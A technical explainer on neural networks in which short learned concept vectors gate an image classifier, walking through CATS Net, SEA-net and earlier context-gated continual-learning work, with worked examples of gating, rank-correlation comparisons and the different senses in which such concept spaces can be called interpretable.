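# Low-dimensional concept vectors that gate a classifier, and whether their concept spaces can be interpreted

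## Concept vectors, gates and the meanings of "interpretable"

A concept vector is a short list of numbers that represents one category, such as apple or bus. A neural network receives it as a control input along with the image to be classified. Given a photograph and the apple vector, the network outputs Yes or No for whether the photograph shows an apple. Replacing the apple vector with the bus vector makes the network check the same photograph for a bus, without changing its weights (the numbers set by training).

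The main example is CATS Net, which Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) presented in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*. CATS Net learns its concept vectors during training, and each has 20 numbers. Guo and colleagues contrast this with ordinary deep networks, where knowledge is entangled across millions of parameters and is hard to separate out or transfer to another network. Twenty numbers are easy to print, compare and edit, but whether a person can understand them depends on what "understand" means.

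### Features, embeddings and gates

Like many image classifiers, CATS Net works in two stages. First, a feature extractor, a network already trained on a large collection of images, turns the photograph into a list of numbers called features. CATS Net uses ResNet50, a standard image network, which produces 2,048 features per photograph. One feature might be high for fur and another for straight metal edges, though most don't have such a clear meaning. A smaller network, the classifier, then turns the features into an answer by taking weighted sums of them, applying a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and repeating this over a few layers.

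An embedding is a list of numbers that gives an item a position in a space where positions carry information about how items relate. The 2,048 features are an embedding of one image. A concept vector is an embedding of a whole category, and all of a network's concept vectors lie in its concept space.

Gating is how the concept vector gets a hold on the classifier. One part of the network, which CATS Net's designers call the concept-abstraction (CA) module, computes a list of gates from the concept vector, one gate for each signal in the classifier. The classifier, or task-solving (TS) module, multiplies each signal by its own gate. An illustration in the paper by Guo and colleagues has four features:

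gates [−0.3, 1.2, −0.1, −0.4] × features [1, 2, 3, 4] = [−0.3, 2.4, −0.3, −1.6]

The multiplication goes entry by entry, so nothing mixes at this step. The gate of 1.2 strengthens the second feature a little. The gate of −0.1 nearly silences the third and also flips its sign. (The paper is not consistent about negative gates. Its methods text describes control signals between 0 and 1, which would rule them out, while its equations take the gate from a point before the function that squeezes values into that range.)

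Extending the example shows why this is enough to change the question. Suppose the classifier adds up the four gated features and treats a higher total as a stronger Yes. One image has features [1, 2, 3, 4] and another has [4, 3, 2, 1]. With the gates above, the totals are 0.2 and 1.8, so the second image is the better match. If the same four gate values are reordered as [−0.3, −0.1, −0.4, 1.2], the totals become 3.1 and −1.1, and the first image is the better match. The classifier itself hasn't changed, but each gate in effect rescales the weight it puts on one feature, so every concept vector produces a slightly different classifier.

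*Feature-wise transformations* (2018), a review of ways to bring in a second input, covers multiplication as well as appending the control vector to the signals and adding a number to each signal. It shows that the last two are equivalent in a plain linear layer. In such a layer, adding shifts the total by the same amount for every image, so it cannot change which of two images scores higher, although it can over several layers with nonlinear steps in between. The review calls multiplication sigmoidal gating when all gates lie between 0 and 1, so that they can let a feature through or weaken it but never change its sign. Gates can also shape what the rest of the network learns. In the simple linear network of *Flexible Task Abstractions Emerge in Linear Networks with Fast and Bounded Units*, training adjusted gates and weights together; the weights settled into groups that each served one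 task, and the gates switched between the groups.

### Two kinds of bottleneck

In this literature, a bottleneck is a narrow part of a network that information has to pass through. Twenty numbers look like one, but what an observer can learn by reading them depends heavily on what passes through them.

In a bottleneck on the evidence, the short vector describes the input. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested on grading knee arthritis and identifying bird species. The network first predicts a list of properties that people named in advance, which for a bird might include wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the label from that list. Each image gets its own vector, and the final step uses only that vector. If the network gets the species wrong, an expert can check the list, correct a mistaken wing colour and see the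 label change.

When the bottleneck is on the question instead, the short vector specifies what the classifier has to decide, and the evidence from the image reaches the classifier by a separate, much wider path. In CATS Net, a vector of 20 numbers selects the question, and 2,048 features from the photograph reach the classifier without passing through that vector. *Feature-wise transformations* accordingly treats the control signal as a description of the task.

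A network might answer Yes to "is this a boat?" whenever there is water in the picture. If the bottleneck is on the evidence and "water" is one of the named properties, the observer could see a high value for water next to each wrong answer. With a bottleneck on the question, the boat vector is the same whether the photograph shows a boat, an empty lake or a cat, so it cannot by itself explain any single answer. The reliance on water is in how the gated classifier uses the 2,048 features.

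An observer may learn about the question from the vector, such as which categories the network handles in similar ways or which change to the vector would turn one question into another. This information is more limited, but it applies to every image. It holds only for the network in question, because the vector's effect depends on that network's trained weights.

A bottleneck on the evidence doesn't guarantee readability either. Training makes the "wing colour" number good at predicting wing colour. But *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that nothing stops that number from also carrying other information about the image, a problem known as leakage.

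### Four senses of "interpretable"

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes networks whose structure explains each prediction from networks that need a separate method to explain them afterwards. CATS Net falls somewhere in between. Its concept vector is a working part of the network, but any names for the vector's 20 numbers come later, when researchers compare them with something people already understand. Interpreting these numbers successfully could mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

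*Readable geometry* means that the distances between concept vectors make sense to a person. For example, apple lies near pear and far from bus. A person could then guess roughly what an unknown vector stands for from its neighbours, even if no single number in the vector means anything.

*Readable axes* are a stronger requirement, because each number on its own should measure something a person can name. Suppose a concept space has two axes, "edible" and "metal", with apple at (1, 0), bus at (0, 1) and a tin of beans at (1, 1). Rotating the whole space by 45 degrees moves apple to (0.71, 0.71), bus to (−0.71, 0.71) and the tin to (0, 1.41). The distances don't change, so the geometry is exactly as readable as before. But the first number now measures edible minus metal and the second measures their sum, which few people would guess. Correct answers alone cannot explain readable axes. The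 CA module starts by taking weighted sums of a concept vector's entries, so a network with rotated vectors and correspondingly rotated weights would give the same answer to every question.

*Predictable effects* concern what happens when someone changes the vector. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version for text models that carries over easily. The variables under study have to be part of the computation that produces the output. Before making a change, the observer predicts how far it will move the output score, then makes the change and measures. The prediction Δ̂ and the observed change Δ must agree within a tolerance ξ set beforehand:

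|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

Suppose the observer predicts that raising the seventh number by 0.5 will raise the Yes score by 0.4, with a tolerance of 0.1. The prediction passes if the measured rise is 0.35 and fails if it is 0.1. The definition also requires changes of a kind that training has prepared the model for. This is sensible because a vector far from all the trained ones may produce answers that are poor evidence of normal operation. An observer could meet this standard with a good table of effects, without naming any of the numbers.

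*Proof of use* is the claim that the classifier relies on the property a concept's label names, which is how most people understand the statement that a network's concepts are interpretable. Suppose a researcher labels the seventh number "metal" because it is high for spoons, hammers and buses, and raising it makes Yes more likely for pictures of such things. The label fits and the effect is predictable, but many metal objects are also grey and shiny, so "grey" or "shiny" would fit these observations equally well. To decide between them, the researcher needs images of objects that have some of these properties without the others, such as a painted metal chair and a grey plastic one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) illustrates the general point with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look the same, weigh the same and feel the same when picked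 up, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, what a researcher can establish about a network's internal variables depends on which variations the researcher has tried, and behaviour alone usually fits several interpretations.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* also cautions that changing a concept's value changes something inside the model, not the object itself. Raising the "metal" value in a vector shows how the classifier responds to that number, but not how it would respond to a chair made of metal.

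### Comparing two spaces by their distances

Most tests of readable geometry rely on representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience for comparing two systems whose dimensions may not correspond. A network has 20 unnamed numbers per concept, while a model of human judgment may have 49 named ones, and there is no way to tell which number should match which. The tutorial *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* compares the problem to asking whether Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo have similar layouts although one city is vastly larger. RSA drops the coordinates, keeps only the distances between items within each system, and tests whether the two tables of distances agree.

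Three items are enough to see how it works. The numbers here are invented:

| Pair | Distance in the network | Rank | Distance in human judgments | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple and pear | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pear and bus | 0.7 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| apple and bus | 0.9 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The two systems use different scales, so the usual practice is to replace each distance by its rank and correlate the ranks. The result is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. With *m* pairs and a difference *d* between the two ranks of each pair, and no ties, it is

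ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

Here the rank differences are 0, 1 and 1 in size, so Σd² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. ρ is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for exactly reversed orderings, and about 0 on average for unrelated orderings. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) recommends ranks because there is seldom good reason to expect a linear relationship between the distances in two systems.

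A score of 0.5 from three items is very weak evidence, because half of all possible orderings would score at least as high. Real comparisons use more items, and *n* items give n(n − 1)/2 distances. Guo and colleagues used 332 concepts to compare CATS Net with models of human concepts, which gives 54,946 distances. These are not independent, because moving one concept changes 331 of them. Researchers therefore test significance by shuffling the item labels in one table many times and counting how often a shuffled table scores as high as the real one. With this many distances, quite small correlations can be statistically significant.

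A ρ of 0.1 or 0.3 means that two systems agree only weakly on how far apart concepts are. If we pick two pairs of concepts at random, unrelated systems will agree on which pair is farther apart half the time. If the distances roughly follow a bell curve, systems with a ρ of 0.1 will agree about 53% of the time, and systems with a ρ of 0.3 about 60%. These values correspond to 1% and 9% shared variation in the ranks. Both can be statistically significant, meaning chance would hardly ever produce them, but they leave most of the ordering unexplained.

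Noise in the data complicates this. Brain recordings are noisy and people differ, so even a perfect model could not reach 1. The best attainable score is the noise ceiling. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) estimates it by correlating each participant's table with the average table of the group, once with that participant included in the average and once without, which gives an upper and a lower bound. The ceiling can be low. In one brain region studied in *Top-down modulation of visual action perception*, a model scored 0.24 where the ceiling ran from 0.23 to 0.31, so it did about as well as the data allowed. (That score is Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, which usually comes out lower than ρ for the same degree of agreement.)

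Two systems can also get a respectable score when they match only coarsely. Suppose both divide a large set of concepts into the same two equal halves, such as living and non-living, and every distance across the divide is larger than every distance within a half. If they agree on nothing else, their ρ is still about 0.75. A positive RSA result may therefore reflect only a few broad groupings. Checking whether the finer structure also matches requires a further comparison within each group.

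RSA also doesn't test the axes. With straight-line or cosine distance, the rotation in the example of the apple, the bus and the tin would leave the score unchanged. With the other common choice, one minus the correlation between two vectors, a rotation can change the score somewhat, but the score still combines all the numbers, so a researcher has to examine the seventh number separately to learn whether it means "metal".

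## Two earlier networks switched by a vector (2018 and 2023)

CATS Net has two predecessors, both from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Like CATS Net, both gate a classifier with a vector. The main difference between them is that the researchers supplied the vectors in 2018, while the 2023 network learned them along with its weights. The 2023 concept space was therefore the first in this line of work to reflect a network's own training.

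### Forty questions about the same faces

*Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) addresses catastrophic forgetting. When a network learns one task and then trains on another, the new training moves the weights away from the values that suited the first task, and performance on that task can collapse. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed together, so lack of room in the network isn't the cause (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*).

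Zeng and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters. A classifier that learned all the characters together reached 97% accuracy. When the characters were learned in sequence, accuracy was 36% with ordinary training and 93% with their own method, orthogonal weights modification.

The method restricts how the weights may change. A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and a change to the weights that is at right angles (orthogonal) to some input leaves the total for that input as it was. So the method computes the ordinary change and strips out whatever part of it would affect old inputs:

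ΔW = κ P ΔW_BP, with P = I − A(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹Aᵀ

Here ΔW_BP is the change that ordinary training would make, κ is the learning rate, and the columns of A are the inputs from earlier tasks. The matrix P, called the projector, does the stripping, and α is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The network doesn't need to store its old inputs. After each task it runs through that task's data once more, takes the average input x̄ of each batch, and updates the projector:

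P ← P − P x̄ x̄ᵀ P / (α + x̄ᵀ P x̄)

Because the update uses averages and a nonzero α, the protection is approximate.

The method has a problem when two tasks share their inputs. Zeng and colleagues wanted one classifier to learn 40 yes-or-no attributes of faces, such as whether a person is smiling or is male, from the same collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. Once the method had protected the answers about smiling, no change it permitted to the weights could alter the total for those faces, so the classifier could not have learned anything else about them.

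Their solution was an extra layer between the feature extractor and the classifier. The extractor, a ResNet50 as in CATS Net, supplies the 2,048 features of a face, F. Fixed random weights **w**ᵢ connect these to 5,000 neurons, each of which sets negative totals to zero and then multiplies the result by a context signal cᵢ that depends on the task:

yᵢ = cᵢ · max(0, **w**ᵢᵀF)

An invented example with two neurons shows how the gates and the projector work together. A face gives the signals [3, 4]. The smiling task has gates [1, 0.5], so the classifier receives [3, 2]. The male-or-female task has gates [0.5, 1], so the classifier receives [1.5, 4]. After the smiling task is learned, the projector allows only weight changes at right angles to [3, 2], such as [−2, 3]. That change alters the smiling total by −2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 0 and the male-or-female total by −2 × 1.5 + 3 × 4 = 9. Without gates,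 the classifier would receive [3, 4] for both tasks, and no permitted change could alter either total.

The gates stretch the feature space along its axes, so Zeng and colleagues' description of the layer as rotating the space is loose. In the example, gates of [1, 0.5] turn the direction of [3, 4] by about 19 degrees but turn another face, [4, 3], by only 16 degrees. A rotation would turn both equally. The published derivation arrives at a pure change of direction by dividing the result by its length, which depends on the face as well as the task. The related claim that gating changes the representation without losing information holds as long as no gate is zero, since anyone who knows the gates could divide them out.

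A revised version, *Continual Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2018), reports an average accuracy of 90.4% over the 40 attributes, very close to that of 40 separate classifiers. Accuracy levelled off after about 20 faces for both easy and hard attributes. But Zeng and colleagues had first trained the ResNet50 on the whole training set with conventional multi-task training, so only the layers after it learned the tasks in sequence, using features already suited to them.

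The saving over separate classifiers is also unclear. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* notes that forgetting is easy to avoid when a network always knows which task it faces, because each task can have its own network, so the challenge is to do better with the same resources. In the first version of the face experiment, each task's code has 5,000 numbers, while a plain linear classifier that reads the 2,048 features directly needs about 2,048 weights. Zeng and colleagues argue that adding outputs for every task fails when the tasks share hidden layers, because those layers would suffer forgetting, and that it scales badly to large numbers of contexts. The face experiment is a weak test of that argument because it has only forty attributes and trains only a single output layer.

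Capacity is limited too, because each task leaves fewer directions in which the weights can change. When Zeng and colleagues shrank the classifier or gave it more Chinese characters to learn, accuracy held steady up to a point and then fell. This pattern closely followed the loss of free directions in the projector.

### Where the context codes came from

In the first version, Zeng and colleagues gave each task a random context code of 5,000 numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to show that the method works with any coding scheme. These codes form a space only in a trivial sense. The distance between any two is close to 28.9 and typically varies by less than 1%, so "smiling" is no nearer to "attractive" than to any other task. The axes can't be interpreted either, because each number belongs to one neuron with random input weights.

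The first version ended with the suggestion that an encoder network could compute the signals from cues about the context, and the revised version added one. It is this version, with what Zeng and colleagues now called the context-dependent processing module, that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published, according to a notice from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019). The context was now the word vector of the task's name, a list of 200 numbers derived from how people use the word in text. A trained encoder turned these 200 numbers into the 5,000 gates. (The encoder sets negative values to zero, so in this version a gate can shut a signal off completely.)

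The published network therefore had a readable concept space, but that space came from language. If "smiling" lies near "attractive" in it, that reflects how the words are used in English text, and they would be just as close if the network had never seen a face. The network's knowledge of faces was in the encoder and the output weights. Individual neurons after the gates are not easy to interpret either. Zeng and colleagues found one that responded to particular combinations of task and facial attribute, a pattern also seen in neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the brain region that inspired the module.

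### Other ways for a vector to steer a network

Gating is one of several options. In feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), which the review *Feature-wise transformations* discusses at length, the control vector **c** sets two numbers for each signal, a scale γᵢ and a shift βᵢ:

yᵢ = γᵢ(**c**) · xᵢ + βᵢ(**c**)

The gates of Zeng and colleagues are the special case of FiLM in which every shift is zero and no scale is negative. A gate can't change a signal of zero, but a shift can raise it, so FiLM can activate a neuron that the image left inactive.

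A hypernetwork goes much further and computes all the main network's weights from the control input. In *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks*, Galanti and Wolf (2020) compared this with the simpler method of embedding the control input and appending the embedding to the main input. They call a design modular if its main network doesn't need to be larger than a network built only for the hardest single task.

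Their result concerns how the size of the main network must grow as the permitted error ε shrinks, when the main input has m₁ dimensions, the control input has m₂, and the functions to be learned are smooth to first order. With a hypernetwork, a main network whose size grows as ε^(−m₁) is enough, which is also the minimum for a single task. With an appended embedding of fixed length, the size must grow at least as fast as ε^(−(m₁+m₂)). If the embedding can grow, this lower bound relaxes only to ε^(−min(m₁+m₂, 2m₁)). When m₁ = m₂ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the main network needs 100 parameters with a hypernetwork and 10,000 with an embedding, up to constant factors. The proofs assume, among other technical conditions, that each function has a unique best approximation.

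Galanti and Wolf also trained both designs to estimate how far an image had been rotated, with the original image as the control input. The hypernetwork made far fewer errors, although its main network had about a tenth as many parameters. It improved as the weight-generating network became deeper, whereas the embedding method did not. They caution that the theorems prove only that modular solutions exist, not that training will find them, though the experiments suggest it often does.

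The theorems don't cover gating. Galanti and Wolf point out that appending an embedding amounts to a hypernetwork that sets only the biases of the first layer, and they find modularity only when the control input sets all the weights. A gated network lies somewhere between these two, because it can rescale every weight that leaves a neuron, but only by a common factor. Gates are easier to inspect than a hypernetwork, which may change every weight when it switches task. Each gate acts on a single known signal, so a researcher can list which signals a vector strengthens and which it suppresses.

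### SEA-net: learning the vectors as well

In *Emergence of Symbols in Neural Networks for Semantic Understanding and Communication*, Chen, Guo and Yu (2023) kept the gates but changed the source of the vectors. In their network, SEA-net (symbol emergence artificial network), each category starts with a random vector of 20 numbers, which training improves. Chen and colleagues call these concept vectors "symbols".

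SEA-net works on CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 categories. A pretrained ResNet18 supplies 512 features per photograph. The classifier has layers of 512, 100 and 10 neurons followed by two outputs, Yes and No. The control module has layers of the same three sizes, and each of its neurons gates the matching neuron in the classifier. The control module's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the gating is sigmoidal. 20 numbers control 622 gates in a classifier with tens of thousands of weights.

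Each training example pairs a photograph with a vector. For some pairs, Chen and colleagues used the vector of a different category, so the right answer is No. They drew a new proportion of mismatched pairs for each batch, anywhere from none to all.

Ordinary training works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error L, and nudges the weights accordingly. The same calculation, carried one step further back, gives the effect of a small change in each number of the input vector. SEA-net uses both and alternates between them from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next. In simplified form, with θ for all the trainable weights, **s** for a concept vector and η for the learning rate:

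Network epoch: θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ, with every **s** fixed

Vector epoch: **s** ← **s** − η ∂L/∂**s**, with θ fixed

The apple vector has no meaning at first. In the first network epoch, the control module and the classifier adapt to it as they would to the random codes of 2018. In the next epoch, the weights stay fixed and the apple vector moves to where the current network recognises apples better. If pears need similar gates, the pear vector tends to move in the same direction. The next network epoch then starts from a slightly better arranged set of vectors. Chen and colleagues ran 2,000 epochs, and CATS Net later used a modified version of the procedure.

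They also added random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction to each of the 20 numbers during training, which made the network better at keeping categories apart. The noise also matters for interpreting the space, because it means a category has to work across a small region around its vector. That is a reason to expect very close vectors to have similar effects.

After training, Yes/No accuracy on new photographs ranged from 0.69 to 0.92 across the 100 categories, where guessing would give 0.5. Answering these Yes/No questions is easier than naming what is in a picture. If the network were right 90% of the time on both matching and mismatched pairs, trying all 100 vectors on one photograph would produce, on average, about ten false Yes answers alongside the true one. The vectors switch the classifier to the right question, but at this accuracy they would be poor at labelling photographs.

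### What the learned vectors resemble

Chen and colleagues grouped the 100 vectors by cosine distance, merging the closest first and continuing until all of them were joined in a single tree. The tree contained clusters of people, animals, trees, fruit, furniture and vehicles. Training had given the network no information about which concepts are alike, such as that a man is more similar to a woman than to a chair, so the clusters are evidence that distances between the vectors can be interpreted.

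Some of the other neighbours are more surprising. Chen and colleagues attribute the closeness of sweet pepper and sunflower to colour, that of snake and worm to shape, and that of mushroom and snail to background. They suggest that palm tree, cloud and sea are close because they tend to appear together. All of these explanations came after the fact. Two vectors may be close because the things are of the same kind, look alike, or are photographed in the same places, and distance alone doesn't show which. It therefore can't show whether the classifier recognises snails by their shells or by the forest floor.

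Chen and colleagues then compared the vectors with human language, using word vectors of the 100 category names. They used a cophenetic correlation, which is related to the RSA scores described earlier but not identical. For each pair of categories, they took the cosine distance between the two word vectors and the height in SEA-net's tree at which the two categories first join a common group. The ordinary correlation between these two numbers over all 4,950 pairs was 0.341, significantly above chance.

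The tree makes this comparison rather coarse. A tree of 100 categories has only 99 joins, so the 4,950 pairs have at most 99 different heights, and every pair that spans the same two groups gets the same value. A correlation of 0.341 means about 12% of the variation is shared. This is consistent with a network that has separated people from vehicles and vehicles from trees, but it gives little information about the order within each group.

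The significance test also calls for some caution. Chen and colleagues estimated what chance would produce by shuffling the elements of the vectors 1,000 times, which breaks up the clusters themselves. Shuffling the category names would have kept the tree intact and tested only whether its clusters match those of language. The comparison also doesn't rule out that the structure comes from the ResNet18 features, which is plausible. The features of a man and a woman are probably alike before SEA-net learns anything, and similar features need similar gates. Comparing the concept vectors with the average features of each category would have shown how much the vectors add.

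Chen and colleagues didn't look for a meaning in any of the 20 individual numbers. Nothing in the training favours one set of axes over a rotated one, except the noise, which acts on each number separately.

### Learning the hundredth category by searching for its vector

If the space of vectors is well organised, it may contain useful points that no trained category occupies. Chen and colleagues tested this by training SEA-net on 99 categories, freezing all its weights, and searching for a vector that would make it recognise the one left out. The search starts from a random vector **s** and adjusts its 20 numbers to reduce

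L = L_CE(new image, Yes) + 0.5 · L_CE(old image, No) + 0.001 · Σᵢ exp(−|**s**ᵢ − **s**|² / 0.01)

L_CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far the output is from the right answer. The first term rewards a Yes to pictures of the new category, and the second rewards a No to pictures of the old ones. The sum in the last term covers the 99 existing vectors **s**ᵢ and pushes the new vector away from any that are close to it. An existing vector contributes 0.37 to the sum at a distance of 0.1, but only about 0.0001 at a distance of 0.3.

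The search used only two images of the new category and one of each old category. Chen and colleagues repeated it with each category in turn as the missing one, ten times each with different images, and report accuracy well above chance for all 100 vectors. They tested each vector on 100 images of the new category mixed with 2,000 of the others. A network that always answers No would be right 95% of the time on this mix, and they don't mention correcting for this in their description of the test. A separate experiment provides stronger support. In it, a second network supplied the missing vector, and Chen and colleagues used random vectors as a control. Categories that had more success in this experiment also tended to have more success in the search.

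The search changes only 20 numbers and leaves the network frozen, so it cannot teach the classifier to detect anything new. It can only select among the gate settings that the control module already produces, which form a surface of at most 20 dimensions within the 622-dimensional space of all possible settings. A category is learnable if some point on that surface suits it. Because the search does find useful points, the vectors are more than arbitrary labels. In the random scheme of 2018, by contrast, each task had its own code and its own adjustments to the output weights, so there was no reason for an unused code to do anything useful.

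The network did clearly worse on some categories, including bee, flatfish, keyboard and worm, when it relied on the search than when it had trained on them in full. These categories tended to lie at the edge of the concept space, far from the others. Chen and colleagues reason that the network cannot build them from what it has learned about the other categories. They compare these categories to the small core of dictionary words that can define all the others but that a person has to learn some other way. Keyboard is a plausible example, since few other categories would train a classifier to respond to rows of small identical squares.

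The worm vector may instead have done badly because the search had too little data. Full training used about 500 images of each category, while the search used two. Worms vary so much in colour and position that two photographs may be too few to locate a good vector, even if one exists. Running the search with all 500 images would separate the two explanations. If the worm vector still did badly, that would mean the frozen network lacks the parts needed to recognise worms.

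### Why separate updates might produce reusable parts

Alternating between updating the weights and updating the vectors may have made SEA-net's weights reusable. Chen and colleagues didn't report a version that updates both together, so their experiments can't show whether it did. Two later studies of other networks help explain what separating the updates could achieve.

The linear network of *Flexible Task Abstractions Emerge in Linear Networks with Fast and Bounded Units*, which trains gates and weights together, is simple enough to solve on paper. It has several weight matrices Wᵖ side by side, each with a single gate cᵖ, and its output is

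y = Σₚ cᵖ Wᵖ x

The network meets two tasks in alternating blocks, and no signal tells it which task is on. The gates learn faster than the weights, and a penalty discourages the gates from going negative or growing too large. Ignoring the penalty, and writing e for the current error and **w**ᵖ for a matrix reduced to its match with each task, the learning rules are

τ_w d**w**ᵖ/dt = cᵖ e and τ_c dcᵖ/dt = **w**ᵖ · e

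Smaller values of the constants τ_w and τ_c make the updates faster. Under the first rule, a matrix learns in proportion to how open its gate is. Under the second, a gate opens quickly if its matrix already points in the direction that would reduce the error. Learning and gating therefore reinforce each other. Once one matrix suits task A slightly better, its gate opens more during A, so it learns more of A and less of B. At the next switch, its gate responds even faster. Without the faster gates and the penalty, both matrices follow whichever task is current, and the network relearns everything after each switch.

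The analytical solution shows how much the difference in speed matters. On a scale where 1 is complete specialisation, a network whose matrices have each fully specialised in one task drops to √(1 − τ_c/2τ_w) halfway through a switch, when the two gates are equally open, given some assumptions of symmetry. This is 0.994 with the main simulation's settings (τ_c = 0.03 and τ_w = 1.3), but would be 0.71 if gates and weights learned at the same pace. Fast gates adjust to the new task before the weights change much, so the matrices keep most of their specialisation. The specialised matrices were also reusable. After training on tasks A, B and C, the network learned sums such as A + B much faster than the version without specialisation.

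SEA-net achieves similar protection by a different method. Its weights are fixed during a vector epoch, so any improvement has to come from choosing better among existing parts. The similarity is limited, because SEA-net receives the category's identity with every image and all categories appear in every epoch, while the linear network has to identify its tasks from the order of the data and specialises more when the blocks are longer.

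*Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (Shan, Minni and Duncker, 2025) divides the work more sharply between two systems. The "how" system is a recurrent network, which processes inputs over time, and its weights are a blend of components. The "what" system is a statistical model with its own training method. It infers which stage of a task is under way, such as watching a stimulus, remembering it or responding. The probability it assigns to each stage sets the share of the matching component in the blend.

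Shan and colleagues trained this pair on three tasks and then froze the recurrent network. The fourth task was to remember a direction and then respond in the opposite one. Each of its stages had occurred in an earlier task, but never in this combination. With only the "what" system still learning, accuracy reached about 83% within 40 trials. Three alternatives that could change all their weights reached only 53% to 64% after 512 trials. One of the three was a hypernetwork, and another used orthogonal projection, as Zeng and colleagues did.

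Shan and colleagues also tried an earlier design in which one network gates the components of another in much the same way, but a single training process adjusts both together. It quickly forgot old tasks as it learned new ones, so gating alone was evidently not enough. The clearest difference between the two designs was that the "what" system had its own objective, to describe the structure of the tasks, and was not trained only to reduce the error. By that standard SEA-net is only half separated, because its vectors and weights are trained in turn but toward the same objective.

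The "what" system is also the easier of the two to interpret, because its states correspond to stages that a person can name, though not always the stages a person would choose. The inputs and required responses look the same while the network waits for a stimulus and while it holds one in memory, and the model merged these two stages into a single state.

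## CATS Net: how twenty numbers reconfigure a classifier

CATS Net follows the same design as SEA-net but differs mainly in scale. SEA-net learned 100 categories of very small photographs, while Guo and colleagues trained CATS Net on ImageNet-1k, a standard set of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They also trained comparison networks whose vectors stayed random throughout training. Those networks performed surprisingly well, which casts some doubt on the idea that the task requires the vectors to be meaningful.

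### One judgment, step by step

Suppose a photograph shows a lifeboat on a beach, and the question is whether it shows a lifeboat. ResNet50, the feature extractor, turns the photograph into 2,048 features, x₀. These are the same whatever the question. Separately, the CA module takes in the lifeboat vector, **c**, and computes 2,048 gates, g₁. The TS module multiplies each feature by its gate and passes the products through its first set of weights, W₁:

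z₀ = x₀ ⊙ g₁, and then x₁ = ReLU(norm(W₁ z₀))

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. "Norm" is batch normalisation, which puts each signal on a standard scale, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result, x₁, has 100 numbers.

The same thing happens twice more. The CA module's second layer supplies 100 gates for x₁, and its third layer supplies 100 gates for the next set of signals, x₂. After the last gating, the TS module computes a Yes score and a No score, and the higher score is the answer. The table counts the weights in each step but leaves out the few thousand parameters for offsets and normalisation.

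| Step | CA module | CA weights | TS module | TS weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 numbers → 2,048 gates | 40,960 | 2,048 gated features → 100 signals | 204,800 |
| 2 | 2,048 → 100 gates | 204,800 | 100 gated signals → 100 signals | 10,000 |
| 3 | 100 → 100 gates | 10,000 | 100 gated signals → Yes and No | 200 |
| Total | | 255,760 | | 215,000 |

The module that processes the concept vector is therefore larger than the classifier it controls. The module's 255,760 weights determine much of how a concept vector affects the classifier.

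### Why a fixed vector gives a different classifier

The CA module never receives the photograph, so for a given concept vector the gates are constants. It then makes no difference whether the network multiplies the signals by the gates or multiplies the weights by them beforehand:

W(x ⊙ g) = (WD)x

Here D is a matrix with the gates on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If you only needed to recognize lifeboats, you could compute the lifeboat gates once, fold them into the TS module's weights and discard the CA module. This would leave an ordinary lifeboat classifier with 215,000 weights. The seashore vector would give another classifier of the same shape with different weights. Guo and colleagues similarly describe the gating as equivalent to having several sets of TS parameters.

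CATS Net in effect stores 1,000 of these classifiers in 490,760 numbers, which are the weights of both modules plus 20 numbers per category. ResNet50's original output layer, which CATS Net doesn't use, has 2,048 weights per category, or about two million in total.

The saving is possible because the 1,000 classifiers can't differ freely. Each gate rescales all the weights that leave one feature by the same factor. Suppose two neurons in the TS module take input from the same two features, the first with weights of 2 and −1 and the second with weights of 4 and 3. If the lifeboat vector sets the gates to 0.5 and 0.1, the effective weights become 1 and −0.1 for the first neuron and 2 and 0.3 for the second. If the seashore vector sets them to 0.1 and 0.5, the effective weights become 0.2 and −0.5 for the first neuron and 0.4 and 1.5 for the second. The second neuron's weight on the first feature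 is always twice the first neuron's.

The later gates partly compensate for this because they act on the neurons themselves, so a vector can silence the second neuron and keep the first. All 1,000 categories share the same 200 neurons, and the vector determines how much each neuron contributes to each judgment.

### The range of the gates

Guo and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a gate is the output of the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), or the weighted sum passed to it, which can be negative. The article doesn't make clear which version CATS Net used, but the released code would show it.

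The difference matters for predicting what a change in the vector will do. If the equations are right, each of the first 2,048 gates is a plain weighted sum of the 20 numbers, so raising the seventh number by 0.5 moves a given gate by a fixed amount, whatever the other 19 numbers are. With a sigmoid, the effect depends on the gate's current value. An increase of 1 in the weighted sum moves a gate from 0.50 to 0.73 if the sum was 0, but only from 0.982 to 0.993 if the sum was 4.

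If gates can be negative, a single neuron could count fur toward Yes under one vector and toward No under another. If they can't, the two roles require separate neurons, and the later gates must select between them. Neither case affects the argument that a fixed vector amounts to a fixed classifier.

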